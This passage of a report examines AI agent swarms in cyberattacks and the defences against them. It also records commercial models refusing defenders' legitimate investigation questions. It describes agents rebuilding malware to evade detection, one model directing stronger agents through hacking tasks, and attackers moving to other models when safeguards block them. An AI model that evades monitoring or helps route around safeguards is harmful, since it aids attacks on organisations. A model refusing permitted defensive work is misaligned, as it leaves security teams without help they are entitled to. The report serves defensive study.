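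A large group of agents gives defenders more chances to detect an attack. Defenders can plant decoys, such as a fake password that no honest employee has any reason to use. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2% chance of trying it, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. In Burton's *The Fine Art of Frustrating the Adversary* (2026), eight Talos researchers recommend this kind of deception, as well as watching for unusual behaviour and removing things an attack depends on.

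If all the agents in a swarm run on one model, they may all recognise a decoy or all fall for it, which makes the result less predictable. Several different decoys are safer than many copies of one. A shared tool creates a similar weakness. Burton's December newsletter mentions ArtexPot, a set of seven decoy systems designed to take control of ARTEX agents that attack them. It could work against many unrelated criminals at once, until they change their tools.

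Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, used public records to trace the OpenAI agents' activity on the internet in 2026. The analysis, which Talos published in November, suggests three habits that defenders may be able to recognise in other swarms:

- Agents store results where they or others can use them later.
- They work in bursts, with pauses while the model reasons.
- They label their own work in ways that can reveal who is doing what.

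OpenAI's agents were unusually easy to trace because they had to improvise with public services. Criminals can build private systems that leave fewer traces, so Fetterman says only that some of these habits may carry over.

Such patterns are becoming more important because attackers can now change their programs quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt it if they did. Recognising known files is less useful against such a group, but it may be harder for the group to hide what the software has to do, such as copying a whole mailbox.

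If the agents share a message board or file store, a defender who finds it may be able to read their plans or cut them off from one another, though the agents may improvise a replacement, as OpenAI's did. If they all rely on one commercial provider, that provider can close their accounts. Attackers can avoid this by spreading their agents over several providers or running an open-weight model themselves, but each of these precautions makes a swarm less convenient.

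Attackers also pay more to work faster. Fetterman quotes an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents finish a job in half the time one would need. Together they use twice as much computation, so the attacker pays twice as much. That may be worthwhile if defenders will respond within hours, but not if nobody is watching.

### Verified identities for agents

Verified identities would tie each agent to a person or company responsible for it. A website could then set one limit for all thousand of an owner's agents, instead of a separate limit for each. As with defences against the Sybil attack, some trusted body would have to check who the owners are.

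The American standards agency NIST began work on the subject in February with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, decide what they may do and keep records that prevent owners from denying their agents' actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November NIST was still discussing what to do next.

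A company can fairly easily identify its own agents, but identification is harder when agents from different organisations meet, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can shut any of them down. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as on a shared marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet and nobody is in charge. Identity checks would be most valuable on the open internet, but they are also hardest to enforce there.

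Attackers can also steal verified identities. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's API key, a code that lets software use a paid account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have looked to an automated check like those of a legitimate customer. An attacker with one strong agent may need only one stolen identity, but an attacker with a swarm has to steal many or run so many agents under one that the sudden increase in activity may alert its owner.

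### What AI companies tell one another

If an attacker uses models from several companies, each company may see too little of the operation to recognise it. Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to talk with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Another company's model suggested short replies for paid human workers, and a third produced pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers. The network deceived people rather than breaking into computers, but criminals could divide a cyberattack between providers in the same way.

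The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main arrangement for such exchanges. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to find attempts to copy their models.

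The Forum said in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared all three kinds of information while complying with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It didn't say how many attacks this had helped stop, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

Its membership is also narrow. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The Chinese developers whose open-weight models appeared in several of the autumn campaigns are not among them. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other AI companies, but even if every developer joined, they would have nothing to report about a model that an attacker runs privately.

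### Testing models in groups

Developers could look for some of these dangers before releasing a model, but testing each model separately may not be enough. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises on its own, but solved 37 to 40% when it directed agents running on GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Testing gpt-oss-120b by itself would not have shown how useful it was for directing other agents.

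The stronger model did most of the difficult work, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Testers need to measure what a group can do without setting off an alarm, as well as whether it can complete the task.

Developers can't test every possible group of models. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before counting different numbers of copies or ways of communicating. A test with 50 agents may cost about 50 times as much as a test with one. They could begin with the most likely combinations, such as their new model working with the best open-weight ones, and give a single agent the same total budget for comparison.

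Reid and colleagues include the testing of groups of agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. Group tests would add little to defences against a strong agent working alone, since ordinary tests already measure what it can do.

### What extra spending buys attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders can both get better results by paying for more computation, but they may not benefit equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), published in July, compared the two. The attack test consisted of 39 hacking challenges. In the defence test, agents searched a fictional company's computer records to answer 31 questions about two break-ins. Each agent tried every task three times, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per try. The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

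| Model | Attack, up to $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Defence, up to $0.80 | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Extra spending helped two of the models more in attack than in defence, while GPT-5.5 gained more in defence. This is partly because Claude Opus 4.8 was already above 90% in defence and GPT-5.5 was above 90% in attack, so each had less room to improve there.

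DeepSeek v4 Flash gives the clearest comparison because it had room to improve at both attack and defence. It gained ten percentage points in attack and none in defence. When the researchers doubled its defence spending limit to $4.20 in a separate run, it still scored only 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that an attacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts, whereas a defending agent that has missed the key record often keeps searching in the wrong place.

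The defence scores are probably too high, because the break-in data had been public for years. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55% when given only the questions and no records to search. Investigating a finished attack is also only one part of defence, and extra spending may have a different effect on finding and fixing flaws beforehand.

Each attempt used a single agent, so the comparison can't show whether swarms favour attackers, but it does offer some evidence about cheap models. With the full budget, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.45 per solved challenge, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 and solved more. With the lower limit, DeepSeek's cost per solved challenge fell to $1.03. The DeepSeek model could compete with a frontier model on price, but it was not dramatically cheaper.

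DeepSeek v4 Flash also used its tools about 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. In a real network, that could give defenders more to notice. If each use had a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, GPT-5.5 would raise at least one in about 2% of attempts and DeepSeek v4 Flash in about 13%. Many of the actions in these exercises would be invisible to a real defender, but the example shows how a weaker agent that makes up for its mistakes with persistence can become easier to catch.

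### Rules for models, systems and computing use

Even when a rule that targets a single model works as intended, attackers can still have other models to use. In the attack test, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family as Sol, refused only 10, and the DeepSeek models refused none. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, though other things may have changed between the two runs.

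Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another American company, which they thought had weaker protection. The safeguards did keep them from using their first choice, but a swarm can use several models, so restricting one may only change which agent does the dangerous part.

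An advantage of rules based on training computation, such as the threshold in the EU's AI Act, is that regulators can find the few companies that train the largest models. However, these rules don't account for how many copies of a model someone runs.

Riegler and Strümke propose regulating complete systems, which would take into account an agent's tools, its software and the other agents it works with. A regulator could then require a company operating a group of agents to keep records and have a way to stop them all. That might have helped at OpenAI, which ran every agent involved. The rule would be harder to apply on the open internet, where a dangerous combination may include agents from several owners and nobody has agreed to be responsible for the whole. Criminals would ignore the rule, but the companies that supply their models or servers might have to comply.

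Governments could also regulate the use of computing power by requiring companies that rent out computers or models to check the identity of heavy users, much as banks have to check their customers. The rule would apply whether a customer ran one strong agent or many weak ones. But it is hard to decide how much use should trigger a check. OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents cost millions of dollars to run, while the hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites spent only about $5,000. A threshold low enough to include that hacker would also include many small businesses, and it would still miss anyone who used hijacked computers.

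### Privacy, false alarms and exclusion

To compare accounts, a provider has to analyse the requests of all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Khilar warns that combining these requests can also create new ways for private information to leak. Stanley points out that a company looking for patterns in its own support calls may face legal limits on how long it can keep transcripts or identity documents. Companies that share evidence with each other can spread the same information further, but they can reduce this risk by sharing signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, instead of whole conversations.

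Detectors are especially likely to flag legitimate teams by mistake, because colleagues often do similar work at the same time. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model from ten accounts, the best detector flagged the customer every week. Khilar also simulated a more active check, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group at random times and sees whether other accounts take over its work. This check exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged between 82% and 98% of legitimate teams that had backup accounts. These mistakes resemble the wrongful flagging of political movements on social media, but here a business may lose access to software it depends on.

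Stanley recommends responses that get stricter as the evidence gets stronger and are easy to reverse. A provider that is 69% sure that a group of accounts is running a campaign might ask the accounts for further proof of identity or limit their riskiest actions while a person investigates. If it banned groups at that level of confidence, nearly a third of them would be innocent.

Identity checks can also shut out harmless people and agents. If websites admit only verified agents, a student's research program or a small company's shopping assistant may lose access because its owner can't afford the check or lives in a country the system doesn't cover. Large companies would comply more easily, which could strengthen their market position.

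Defenders can lose access too. Cisco Talos warns that refusals by commercial models can slow the agents that security teams use. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts at the defence questions, or about 5%. If an investigation needs 20 such answers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusal, there is about a 64% chance that the model will refuse at least once.
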